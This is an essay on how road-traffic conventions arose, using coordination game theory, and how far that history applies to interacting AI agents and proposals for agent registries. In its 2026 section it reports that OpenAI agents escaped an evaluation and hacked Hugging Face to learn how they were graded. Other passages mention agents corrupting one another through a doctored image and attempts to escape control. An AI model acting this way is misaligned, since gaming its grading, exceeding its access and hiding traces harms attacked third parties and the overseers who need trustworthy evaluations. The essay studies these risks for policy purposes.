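# How crashes and laws shaped the rules of the road, and how far the comparison with AI agents holds

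## What a traffic convention is, and why AI agents are compared with drivers

Traffic rules are the laws and customs that let strangers share a road without hitting one another. Within one country, nearly all drivers keep to the same side, stop at the same colour of light and give way in the same order. Reaching this agreement took about a century of motoring, during which crashes killed large numbers of road users. Some people expect, based on that history, that AI agents from different developers will also learn to work together once they are in use. (An AI agent is an AI system that takes several steps towards a goal with little human direction along the way.) Others answer that the roads needed deliberate rule-making, or that AI agents differ too much from drivers. Part of the dispute is about facts, and the rest depends on a small piece of game theory, the mathematical study of choices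 whose results depend on what other people choose.

### Two drivers on a narrow road

Two cars approach each other on a road just wide enough for both. They pass equally safely whether both drivers keep to their own right or both keep to their own left, but they meet head-on if one keeps left and the other right. *Convention for One* (2026), a short philosophical note on the subject, gives each driver the standard payoff of 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't.

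| | Driver B keeps left | Driver B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Driver A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a coordination game, where the parties do well only if their choices fit together. The drivers' interests don't conflict, and neither driver prefers one side of the road to the other. But the table has two good cells and no basis for choosing between them.

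Suppose there are many drivers, a share *p* of them keeps right, and each driver is equally likely to meet any other. A driver who keeps right meets a matching driver with probability *p*, so the average payoff from keeping right is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*. The average payoff from keeping left is 1 − *p*, so keeping right is better when *p* is above one half. If 60 per cent of drivers keep right, the payoffs are 0.6 for keeping right and 0.4 for keeping left. Drivers on the left then have a reason to switch, and each switch increases the advantage of keeping right. If only 40 per cent keep right at the start, the same process leads everyone to keep left.

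When each driver goes left or right with 50 per cent probability, neither choice beats the other. Collins (2013), in *Spontaneous order*, recounts that the economist Robert Sugden counted this as a third equilibrium (a state in which nobody gains by changing course alone), beside "all left" and "all right". Half of all meetings go wrong in this state, and any small imbalance tips the population towards one side or the other.

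The severity of a crash doesn't change the tipping point. If a mismatch were worth −1,000 instead of 0, the tipping point would still be one half, because a mismatch hurts the driver on the left as much as the driver on the right. Deaths make it more urgent to agree on a side, but they don't favour either side. The tipping point does move if one side is better than the other when everyone keeps to it. If matching on the right were worth 2, matching on the left 1 and a mismatch 0, keeping right would be worth 2*p* on average and keeping left 1 − *p*, so the rest would switch to the right once more than one third of drivers kept right.

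Once most drivers keep to the same side, the convention needs little enforcement. If 99 per cent of drivers keep right, a driver who keeps left has an expected payoff of 0.01. Young (2015), in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, observes that pure coordination requires no punishment of deviants, because failing to coordinate already leaves them worse off. He adds that such patterns persist for long periods, even when conditions have changed, and then shift quickly once enough people have switched. Communities that seldom meet can settle on different patterns even if they are otherwise alike. A country therefore cannot change sides one driver at a time, and Sweden moved all its traffic from left to right at once in 1967.

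### Lewis and Schelling

The philosopher David Lewis built his 1969 definition of convention on games of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives it in full, and for keeping right it comes to this. Among the drivers of some population, keeping right is a convention if and only if:

1. everyone keeps right;
2. everyone expects everyone else to keep right;
3. everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
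4. everyone prefers that everyone keep right, provided that at least all but one do;
5. there is a rival pattern, incompatible with the first, that everyone would prefer in the same way if at least all but one followed it.

All of this must also be common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lewis later allowed for occasional exceptions. The fourth condition keeps people following a convention, and the fifth makes it arbitrary.

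Philosophers have disputed nearly every clause of Lewis's definition. Some reject the common-knowledge condition, and Tyler Burge argued that people can follow a convention without knowing that any alternative exists. These objections matter more than usual for machines, because a driverless car that keeps right hardly holds beliefs about other drivers' beliefs. Its programmers made it keep right because the traffic around it already did. A looser version of Lewis's idea avoids these objections and is enough for comparing drivers with software. On this version, a convention is a pattern of behaviour that each party follows because the others do, where another pattern would have worked as well.

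Lewis drew on the economist Thomas Schelling, who had asked how people who cannot talk to each other settle on one solution out of several. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960), describes a man who loses his wife in a department store. Each looks for a place so obvious that the other will be sure it is obvious to both. Schelling tried similar puzzles on what he called an unscientific sample. When people had to name heads or tails and would win by agreeing, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. When they had to meet a stranger in New York City with no place or hour fixed, an absolute majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and almost all of them chose noon. Schelling called such a solution a focal point. Which solution stands out depends on the people choosing, and his respondents may have chosen Grand Central because they lived in New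 Haven, Connecticut.

A government can also create a focal point. In *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, the legal scholar Richard McAdams (2000) imagines a state where drivers have no settled side of the road and the government announces "Drive on the right" without threatening any penalty. The announcement may be enough, since each driver now expects the others to keep right and does best by joining them. McAdams grants that drivers would eventually settle on a side without any government, but he argues that law can get them there sooner and can also dislodge an existing convention. Both sides of the argument over whether AI agents need a rule-maker can therefore draw on his account.

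### Three kinds of traffic rule

Many of the rules drivers must obey are not conventions, and treating them all as the same kind of rule makes road history easy to misread.

Which side of the road people drive on is an arbitrary convention, and so are the colours of a traffic signal. Lewis modelled cases like the colours with a signalling game, which *Convention for One* describes. One party sees the situation and sends one of two signals, and the other party sees only the signal and acts on it. Red could have meant "go", because either assignment of meanings to signals works as long as both parties use the same one.

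Priority rules settle who gives way. Sugden (2005), in *Coordination*, takes two drivers nearing a crossroads, each of whom can slow down or maintain speed. If only one slows, both get through and the one who slowed loses a moment. If both slow, they still have to work out who goes first, which is worse for both. If neither slows, they may well collide. With the outcomes ranked from 3 (best) to 0 (worst), the game looks like this:

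| | Driver B slows | Driver B keeps speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver A slows** | 1, 1 | 2, 3 |
| **Driver A keeps speed** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |

At a crossroads, the drivers have to do different things, and each would slightly prefer that the other waited. But the driver who waits still wants the other to go, because two stopped cars are worse than one. Both therefore want the rule kept whichever of them has to wait, so the crossroads still fits Lewis's definition. A yield sign settles who waits by marking one of the roads, and Grueneisen (2019) describes such rules as self-reinforcing once they are common knowledge. McAdams (2008), in *Beyond the Prisoners' Dilemma*, repeats Schelling's conjecture that drivers at a failed traffic light will follow even a bystander who steps out and directs them, although the bystander has no authority to punish anyone.

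Some road encounters are harsher than Sugden's. *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado et al., 2023) uses the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other on a single-lane road and the first to swerve lets the other through. In McAdams's version, both drivers get 2 if both yield. If only one yields, he gets 0 and the other gets 4. If neither yields, both get −1. A driver who swerves alone would have preferred the other to swerve too, so Lewis's fourth condition fails. How far a priority rule counts as coordination therefore depends on how much the driver who gives way minds the wait, which is a few seconds at an ordinary junction.

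Speed limits and drink-driving laws address a different problem from the choice of which side to drive on. A drunk driver who hits a tree has not failed to match anyone else's choice. A driver who speeds on a busy road saves time while putting others at risk, and would save that time even if everyone else obeyed the limit. This is closer to the prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. According to McAdams, problems of cooperation require a change in payoffs, while problems of coordination require only the right expectations. An announcement might settle which side people drive on, but a speed limit usually needs fines behind it. Speed does involve some coordination, because drivers have reason to keep pace with the traffic around them. A fall in road deaths alone is therefore weak evidence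 that drivers learned to coordinate, since they may have crashed less because fewer of them were drunk.

### Why AI agents resemble drivers

Suppose a haulage firm's AI agent asks a warehouse's AI agent for a loading slot at ten o'clock. The haulier's agent was designed to treat silence as a yes, while the warehouse's agent, built by a different developer, was designed to drop any request that nobody confirms. Each works well with agents from its own developer. But when they deal with each other, the lorry arrives to find the gate closed, because the warehouse's agent has dropped the request that the haulier's agent took as accepted.

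Miscoordination is a bad outcome among parties who want the same thing but whose actions are incompatible. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from conflict, in which the agents' goals differ, and from collusion, in which agents cooperate where people want them to compete. Its simplest example is the side of the road, since driving on either the left or the right keeps drivers safe as long as everyone uses the same side. Hammond, Chan and colleagues also ran an experiment in which models trained on US and Indian driving conventions mostly failed to clear a path for emergency vehicles.

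Testing each agent alone will not reveal that their conventions are incompatible. Where agents share a goal, Hammond and colleagues point out, there may be a vast number of good solutions that are incompatible with one another. Keeping right, for example, is safe only if oncoming drivers also keep right. In a two-player contest where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as chess, a strategy that is part of an equilibrium guarantees at least a certain result even against an opponent who plays something unexpected, so a developer can perfect such a program in isolation.

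Agents have one large advantage over motorists because they can talk to each other. In *The Economics of Convention*, Young (1996) asks readers to imagine the inconvenience if two drivers had to get out and negotiate which side to take every time they met. Software may be able to do this in a fraction of a second. If agents want the same outcome, one can announce what it will do and the rest can follow, since none has a reason to lie. For this reason, Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. This is a serious reason for optimism, but communication won't always help. Some decisions leave no time for messages, or sending them would use too many resources. Agents also have to know that there is something to settle, and neither agent at the loading bay had a reason to ask what silence meant.

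Where communication fails, agents need conventions. As on the road, people can design these in advance, or agents can develop them through use as they adapt to one another.

### How a crash becomes a rule

The hopeful reading of road history relies on accident feedback, in which people notice, record and explain a failure, then change a rule or a design because of it. For example, two cars collide at an unmarked crossroads (failure). A passer-by sees the wreck (notice), and a police officer writes it down (record). Someone at the council finds four similar reports from the same corner and works out that drivers on both roads believed they had priority (explanation). The council puts up a yield sign (changed rule), and local drivers learn to obey it (adoption).

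If any link fails, the crashes continue. Adoption is easy to forget. Under British guidance since 2022, drivers turning into a road should give way to pedestrians waiting to cross it, but Poulter (2026) warns in *Yield Decisions And Perceived Right Of Way At Junctions* that having a traffic rule does not necessarily mean people know about it or follow it. For AI agents, notice and explanation look like the weaker links. A lost loading slot may look like an ordinary delay, unlike a wrecked car, which blocks the street until somebody deals with it. When several agents act at once, it can also be unclear whose action produced the result, a problem Hammond and colleagues discuss as credit assignment.

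On the roads, this process had three properties that may not carry over to software.

It took years, sometimes decades, for lessons from crashes to become traffic rules. Software can change overnight, which could mean faster repairs, or more damage before anyone understands the fault.

The rules of the road depended on people to swerve around each other's errors, act as witnesses, argue over blame and rewrite them when needed. When AI agents deal mainly with other agents, fewer people are in a position to do any of this.

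Road traffic's failures were also weakly correlated. One driver misjudging a bend in Leeds did not cause a thousand others to make the same mistake that afternoon, so each failure did limited damage and the rest of the traffic carried on. Failures are correlated when many units make the same error at once because they share software, data or a trigger. Developers derive many AI systems from a single underlying model, and Hammond and colleagues suggest that this may make it easier for such systems to reason about one another. Sharing a model can also lead them all to make the same mistake.

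## The case that experience will correct AI agents as it corrected road traffic

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, set out the hopeful reading of road history in *The risks of AI are real but manageable* (July 2023). The first car crash came soon after the first cars, he wrote, but "we didn't ban cars". People instead adopted speed limits, safety standards, licensing and drink-driving laws, and were better off after a lot of turbulence. He compared AI in 2023 to cars in the years before speed limits and seat belts.

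Gates doesn't think the problems will solve themselves. He expects governments to write new laws and to build up the expertise to write them well, though he thinks people can learn some lessons without legislation, as most eventually learned to distrust fraudulent emails from supposed foreign princes. He also opposed stopping AI development in the meantime, because criminals wouldn't stop. Pringle (2023), in *Bill Gates likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons*, interpreted this as a veiled criticism of an open letter, signed by Elon Musk, that called for a six-month pause on systems more advanced than OpenAI's GPT-4.

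Gates's essay excludes AI that could learn any subject or task, but today's agents are much closer to that than the "purpose-built" systems he had in mind. Fortune (2026) reported that by January 2026 he considered AI-designed bioterrorism a greater risk than a natural pandemic. The laws he names are not conventions like keeping right, so his comparison better supports the claim that societies can control a dangerous machine than the claim that machines from different makers will come to work together.

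### AI as normal technology

The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published a much fuller argument in April 2025, *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which brought great change, but over decades and under human control. Like Gates, they are writing about accidents and other harms in general, so applying their argument to conventions between agents extends it.

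Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. Before a new capability affects the world, somebody has to build a product and other people have to change how they work. This happens slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of software to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as scoring the risk that someone will commit a crime. Most used statistical methods that were decades old.

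One reason for the delay is that complex models fail in ways that testing misses. The hospital software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. That input predicted sepsis very well in the test data, but in use it became available only after the doctor had spotted the sepsis without the tool's help.

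Driverless cars show how a slow start leaves time to learn. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human player in a few hours. Driverless cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data, which improved the software. This loop took over two decades because safety limited how far each round could expand on the one before. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra attributes such delay to developers having to wait for failures to happen and to people possibly not wanting to be guinea pigs in the meantime. The delay is useful to everyone else because the early failures happen while few cars are on the road.

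Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same filter to catch badly behaved agents. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important.

As evidence that adoption is slow, Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. The survey was done before agents were in wide use, so it is weak evidence about them now. The sepsis tool can also be used against their argument, because hospitals adopted it and it failed on patients.

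### Markets and regulators

Slow adoption leaves time to learn, but firms also need a reason to use that time. On this point, Narayanan and Kapoor compare four companies that worked on driverless cars. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, had a reputation for cautious deployment and voluntary openness, and it had the best safety results. Cruise expanded more aggressively, did worse on safety and was due to close in 2025. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and the company had to sell the unit. Critics have often accused Tesla of using its customers as beta testers. In April 2025 it faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, and how much they would eventually hurt the company was still unknown.

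The safer companies in this group also did better in the market, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that safety was part of the cause. Four companies are a small sample, and the outcome for one was not yet known. The best evidence for a causal link is Cruise, which fell behind Waymo largely because a regulator took away its licence. But customers alone might have punished Cruise much more slowly, or not at all.

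Narayanan and Kapoor would accept much of this. They describe regulation of driverless cars as "small but helpful" because several authorities set standards and gathered evidence, and the threat of losing a licence restrained companies. They also list industries, including steamboats, mining, meatpacking and early aviation, in which competition made safety worse until governments intervened. Buyers could not easily judge how safe a product was, and firms could leave other people to bear the cost of accidents. Once regulation made firms pay for poor safety, they stopped competing by cutting safety measures.

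Their closest example to a world of interacting agents is the "flash crash" of 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. Automated high-frequency trading probably contributed. Regulators responded with new curbs, including circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too far. This fits the hopeful pattern well, since everyone could see the failure, the market survived it and a rule followed. But people imposed that rule from outside, rather than the trading programs arriving at it by adapting to one another.

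Two of Narayanan and Kapoor's own caveats apply to the road comparison. The first is that when a vehicle crashes, it is fairly easy to trace the harm to a faulty product, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. With social media, researchers still dispute which harms the recommendation algorithms cause, and neither markets nor regulators have done much to correct them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others social media. The second caveat is that transport has had more than a century to develop its standards. In the early decades of motoring, people didn't regard safety as the carmaker's responsibility. Waymo and Cruise were therefore competing under expectations that had taken a long time to develop, and those expectations won't apply to AI agents unless lawmakers or courts extend them.

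### How the argument changed in 2026

In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted that AI's economic effects would come slowly but thought its dangers justified exceptional government powers. Narayanan and Kapoor said explicitly that slow adoption doesn't protect against deliberate misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change its workflows.

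They still oppose what they call extraordinary intervention, which they identify by three marks: it restricts activity because of harms that have not yet happened, it falls on people who are not directly responsible for those harms, and it bypasses the normal process of making law. An intervention can have one mark without the others, and each one makes it harder to justify. An ordinary speed limit has none of them, because it came after crashes, it binds the drivers who create the danger, and a legislature can debate it. A ban on releasing certain AI models would restrict developers because of what some of their users might do.

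Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. When malicious programs called worms began spreading across the internet, governments didn't restrict access to computers. Companies paid outsiders to report flaws, built safer browsers and repaired faults faster. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that this transition was "not smooth or painless". Fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and government action might have reduced the damage. They also admit that governments have underinvested in resilience, partly because it needs many agencies and organisations to work together. Their position in May 2026 was that experience can correct AI if governments do the ordinary work of policy, but that harsher and less effective measures will follow if they don't.

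Events that summer led Kapoor and Narayanan to make a larger revision to their view. In one incident, hundreds of OpenAI's agents reached the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) wrote that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They now want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do.

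Both admissions weaken the 2025 argument at important points. If agents can do harm while their developer is still testing them, slow adoption by hospitals and banks doesn't limit that harm. And if leading companies skip basic precautions, market pressure has not yet made them careful, as Cruise's fate suggested it would. But Kapoor and Narayanan also found support for their view in the same incidents. The agents' behaviour came to light while they were bad at hiding their traces and far from causing serious harm, and the public reacted fiercely. This gave companies an early warning, which will help if they act on it.

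In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the whole framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, for example through AI systems that improve themselves. As recently as November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) maintained in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that people and organisations will set the pace of change more than AI's capabilities will. They called resilience the most neglected defence and argued that it must become central.

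### Why software might learn faster than drivers

Some AI developers go further than Gates or Narayanan and Kapoor, arguing that every copy of a system can benefit from one copy's mistake. A human driver learns mostly from his own mistakes, and what he learns doesn't help other drivers. With software, developers can record what went wrong, replay it after making a change, and send the fix to every copy. *The Waymo Driver's Rapid Learning Curve* (Waymo, 2023) describes the company's updates as working "as if a driving lesson for one teaches the whole fleet".

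Its example was a night in early 2023 when very heavy fog in San Francisco's Balboa Terrace neighbourhood caused what the company called a temporary issue for its cars. Engineers tested the same scenario on software released shortly afterwards and concluded that the cars could now get through. Waymo (2018) had already claimed that it could recreate any encounter from the road in simulation and then make it harder by varying the details. CleanTechnica reported in *Waymo Showers Us With More Information On Driving Simulation* (2026) that the company had more recently started to simulate situations none of its cars had met. If such simulations are accurate enough, engineers can learn how to handle a situation before it causes a crash.

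A made-up example shows how large the advantage could be. Suppose each driver makes a mistake at a confusing junction about once a year and learns from the first one. A thousand human drivers will make a thousand mistakes before all of them have learned. A fleet of a thousand robotaxis (driverless taxis) that makes mistakes at the same rate will make about 2.7 a day (1,000 ÷ 365). If engineers take two weeks to fix the software, the fleet will make about 38 mistakes before the fix, but if they take a year, it will make about a thousand, as many as the human drivers.

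So the advantage depends on how quickly engineers find the fault and on whether the repair works, which robotaxi software recalls can test. The fog example is Waymo's own account of its tests, and it doesn't include how the cars performed in the next heavy fog.

An update reaches every copy of one developer's software but no other developer's, so it may not fix a failure between two developers' systems. Suppose that, after the mix-up at the loading bay over what silence meant, the haulier's developer changes its agent to treat silence as a no, while the warehouse's developer changes its agent to hold every slot until someone cancels. Both updates go out overnight, and the next morning the warehouse holds a slot for a lorry that isn't coming. Fast learning doesn't settle a convention unless the developers also agree on who will change, or one of them leaves its agent unchanged long enough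 for the other to adapt.

### Releasing AI gradually in order to learn

In March 2025, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, argued in *How we think about safety and alignment* that developers should release AI systems in stages so they can learn from how people use them. The company had once expected artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most cognitive tasks, to arrive in a sudden leap. Lessons from weaker systems would then be of limited use, though treating those systems with extreme caution would make sense as practice for the leap. OpenAI followed this reasoning in 2019, when it at first withheld its GPT-2 model. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, with people making the next one safe by learning from the current one. It calls this approach "iterative deployment" and argues that it also gives society time to adapt.

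OpenAI accepts that a future model's risks may become unacceptable even given its benefits, in which case it might test the model in controlled settings or offer it only to trusted users. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at the company, still objected that its argument subtly favoured release unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). His objection also applies to the road comparison, because waiting for crashes before writing rules means accepting that people will be hurt to provide the evidence.

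A smaller release can reduce that harm. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a limited internal release that exposed failures the company's tests had missed. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, replayed some of the cases with stronger safeguards and then restored access. It learned from these failures within weeks, with people involved at every step, but it also owned the model and the records and could shut the model off itself.

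### What the hopeful view has to assume

Experience can correct AI agents only if society survives their failures, as it survives each road crash. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that AI could produce an exception, such as an agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data on a catastrophic scale. The company responsible might later go out of business, but that would be little comfort after so much damage. They see this mainly as a reason to prevent any one company from becoming that powerful.

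People also have to notice the failures. The public AI Incident Database draws on news reports, so it mostly contains incidents that journalists found worth reporting, and they are unlikely to report an empty loading bay. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to require reports of harmful events, which would help when someone recognises the failure.

Then somebody has to find the cause. At the loading bay, the haulier's and the warehouse's logs would each show an agent working as its developer intended. Only a person who read both would see the mismatch, and the two companies may have commercial reasons not to share their records.

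Finally, the repair has to arrive while it still applies. A yield sign kept working from one year to the next because the cars and drivers stayed much the same. AI developers replace their models far more quickly, and OpenAI cautions that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. A developer can preserve part of a lesson by turning an old failure into a test and running it on each new model. But the test covers only the recorded failure, and a new model may pass it and still fail in a slightly different case.

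## The case that the road record gives little comfort

Two objections to the hopeful reading of road history are easily confused. People who raise the first accept the comparison between drivers and AI agents but draw the opposite lesson from it. Common rules made the roads orderly, but only after a great many road users had died, so agents should have common rules early. The second objection is that agents differ too much from drivers for road history to be a guide. Someone who holds this view can still want early rules, but has to argue for them on other grounds.

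### The argument for early rules

The United States had no model traffic code for all its states until national conferences met in 1924 and 1926, about three decades after the first American cars. On this reading, crashes showed that common rules were needed, but people still had to agree on them. If they had met twenty years earlier, they might have saved many lives, and the developers of AI agents could meet now to agree on common rules.

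Few people who want early institutions for AI agents base their case on road rules. The most prominent advocate of such institutions is Gillian Hadfield, who works on law and AI at Johns Hopkins University. Her *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) uses car registration as one example among many, alongside medieval guilds, pesticides and the surnames that China's Qin dynasty imposed in the fourth century BCE. Her main model is the company register. The legal scholar Kevin Werbach also bases the agent registry he proposes in *Agents, Inc* on corporate law. A law article whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) relies more on road rules, since it borrows from those for driverless cars and motor carriers as well as those for aircraft, ships and drones.

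*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses traffic mainly as an illustration. It likens most AI safety research, which tries to improve the agent itself, to driver training. It calls for more work on shared systems outside the agents that shape how they interact, the equivalent of traffic lights, roundabouts and emergency lanes. None of these proposals is based on a history of crashes. They are also not fully independent of one another, because Hadfield is a co-author of Chan and colleagues' paper and of several other works discussed below.

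### Registers, identifiers and incident reports

Hadfield begins by asking whom a supplier sues when an AI agent doesn't pay. She takes up a test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in which someone gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. Such an agent might sign supply contracts, rent warehouse space and hire people. If a company breaks a contract, the other side can check a public register to find out who accepts legal papers for the company, but no comparable register exists for agents.

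Hadfield would have governments create a registry of AI agents and require businesses to check it before dealing with an agent, much as a bank checks that a company exists before opening an account for it. Much of the enforcement would come from these checks, because if a government revoked an agent's registration, its customers would have to stop dealing with it and it would quickly lose its economic value.

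The summer's attack on Hugging Face shows why identification matters. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, but nothing in the network traffic gave it a standard way to identify OpenAI as responsible. OpenAI had separately noticed odd activity in its own evaluation, and the source became clear only when the two investigations connected. This was like a collision with a car that had no number plate, whose owner was separately investigating the same accident.

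A workshop of 25 people in August 2026 produced a more detailed scheme, which Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe. Each agent would carry an identifier that means little on its own, "like a license plate". An independent registry would link it to a legally responsible person or company and disclose that link when necessary. The other party to a deal could ignore the identifier, confirm that it exists or ask for details, depending on how much was at stake. The scheme also has to handle problems that number plates never did, because developers can copy an agent, split it into versions or merge it with another, and an agent may exist for 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

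An identifier of this kind would work best where agents need other people's cooperation, as they do in buying, hiring or banking. It would do less against hackers, because they don't ask their victims to verify who they are. It also wouldn't have saved the loading slot in the earlier example of the haulier and the warehouse. Each firm would have known whose agent it was dealing with, but not what that agent's silence meant.

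For that, agents need a shared way of communicating, and companies are already building several. Chan and colleagues mention Google's protocol for messages between agents, and another in which agents agree on a data format in ordinary language and then switch to it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) surveys such protocols, along with commercial products that manage agents' identities and access, and concludes that they still don't settle who is legally answerable for an agent's actions. Hammond and colleagues predicted roughly this pattern in February 2025. Firms have good reason to supply communication protocols, since more useful agents bring in revenue, but they may undersupply tools for monitoring and reporting incidents.

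Incident reporting is the proposal most like learning from road crashes. A developer can monitor its own agent, but it can't see what happens after that agent passes a harmful instruction to someone else's agent. Chan and colleagues therefore want agents to be able to file reports, with a way to filter out false ones, since there could be many. They suggest that reports might be confidential, as in aviation, because companies worry about their reputations. When they wrote, several civil-society groups were collecting reports of AI incidents, but nothing committed governments or companies to respond. Hadfield and colleagues would add a regular public report, perhaps quarterly, on how each company's models behave after release, including attempts to escape control or collude.

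Most of these measures would help people find out what went wrong and who was responsible, rather than set rules for how agents behave. That strengthens the argument for acting early, because even someone who trusts experience to correct AI agents needs a way to learn what happened.

### Why not wait?

Delay can also make it harder to switch to a better rule, as the internet's routing system illustrates. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce which destinations they can reach, and the protocol has no way to verify those announcements. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube at home and accidentally sent out routing information that took the site down worldwide. Chan and colleagues report that networks have still been slow to adopt a verifiable version. No network gains much by switching until enough others have switched too. Sweden overcame the same difficulty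 by moving all its traffic to the other side of the road at once.

This is a good reason to settle on sound standards before AI agents are widespread, but it is also a reason not to rush. The routing protocol was itself a common rule, and its weakness persisted because everyone had adopted it. A hurried standard for agents could preserve a mistake in the same way.

Hadfield suggests starting with rules that commit governments to very little. In 2023, she and two colleagues proposed that developers of the most advanced models register them and disclose their size, training data, test results and known risks. Registration wouldn't require a model to pass any test. Officials would learn which models exist, and legislators could decide later what to forbid.

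Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, would probably accept much of this. They already want governments to require reports of harmful events and companies to be liable for what their agents do. Holding companies liable is easier if a register shows whose agents they are. Chan and colleagues also thank Kapoor for comments.

Narayanan and Kapoor would probably object to one use of Hadfield's register. She would let the government suspend models before they had harmed anyone if one developer found a dangerous capability that others had not yet tested for. This has at least two of the three features they use to identify extraordinary intervention, because it acts on harm that hasn't happened and may restrict developers for what their users might do. Revoking an agent's registration after it had broken the law would have neither feature.

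They could also doubt that anyone can write good detailed rules in advance. A committee drafting rules for hospital software, for example, might well have failed to foresee the flaw in the sepsis tool. Hadfield would agree that regulators know too little, but she rejects the "normal technology" label and doesn't expect ordinary legal methods to close the gap. Researchers can buy a car, crash it and take it apart, but they can't do this with a leading AI model that its developer keeps secret. If they test the model over the internet, they may not know whether the developer has since changed it.

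### The argument that agents are not like drivers

That difference between cars and models is part of the other objection, that road history is a poor guide to AI agents. Hammond and colleagues' catalogue of risks contains most of the material needed to refute the road comparison, though that isn't their aim.

The clearest difference between drivers and AI agents is speed. In the flash crash of 2010, US shares lost about $1 trillion in value in 15 minutes, and trading volume rose to almost eight times that of the day before. Later studies concluded that trading algorithms contributed to the crash but didn't cause it. Competition forces firms to use trading agents that act much faster than the people overseeing them, who have little time to react when something goes wrong. Two drivers who misread each other at a crossroads can often still brake. Markets now have circuit breakers that pause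 trading to give people time to react, but these work because an exchange can monitor prices. It's less clear what measurement could have triggered an alarm at the loading bay.

Agents that keep adapting to one another may also never settle on a rule. In the simple model of drivers choosing a side of the road, each driver adjusts to the majority, and soon everyone keeps to the same side. But Hammond and colleagues cite different results for Q-learning, a method by which a program learns through trial and error how much each action is worth. A single program will find the best policy under modest conditions, but several learning together with partly conflicting goals can cycle between policies indefinitely. These results matter more for merging and giving way, where each driver would rather go first, than for choosing a side of the road.

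Many agents may run on a few similar models, because only rich companies can afford to train the best ones and the training data overlap heavily. People's mistakes tend to differ and partly cancel out, but as Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents*, copies of one agent may all err in the same direction, so that their mistakes add up across the economy.

Failures can also spread from one AI agent to another, much further than a car crash spreads in a pile-up. Hammond and colleagues describe research in which a single doctored image could corrupt a network of up to a million agents as they exchanged messages. The number of steps needed grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of corrupted agents doubled at each step, for instance, one would become a million in 20 steps.

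AI agents can also change quickly. Developers can retrain a model, rewrite the software around it or change its instructions, so the agent on the other side of a deal may behave differently than it did last month. Passing on experience doesn't guarantee that agents will improve. In one experiment that Hammond and colleagues report, populations of agents played a repeated game in which each could gain by exploiting the others, and each generation could inherit the strategies that had worked. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time throughout. Those on OpenAI's GPT-4 started at around 70 per cent and declined, and those on Google's Gemini were often below 60 per cent. The same process led different models to different results, although these are old models and the game tested willingness to cooperate, not agreement on a convention.

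Some harm can't be undone. Chan and colleagues propose "rollbacks", tools that reverse an agent's actions as a bank reverses a fraudulent payment, but they accept that nothing reverses a physical injury. Rollbacks could also make developers and users less careful, since somebody else would bear the consequences of their mistakes. Road deaths were just as irreversible, but society could keep learning from crashes because each one killed few people. Irreversible harm is a stronger objection to the comparison when many agents make the same error, or pass it on, before anyone can stop them.

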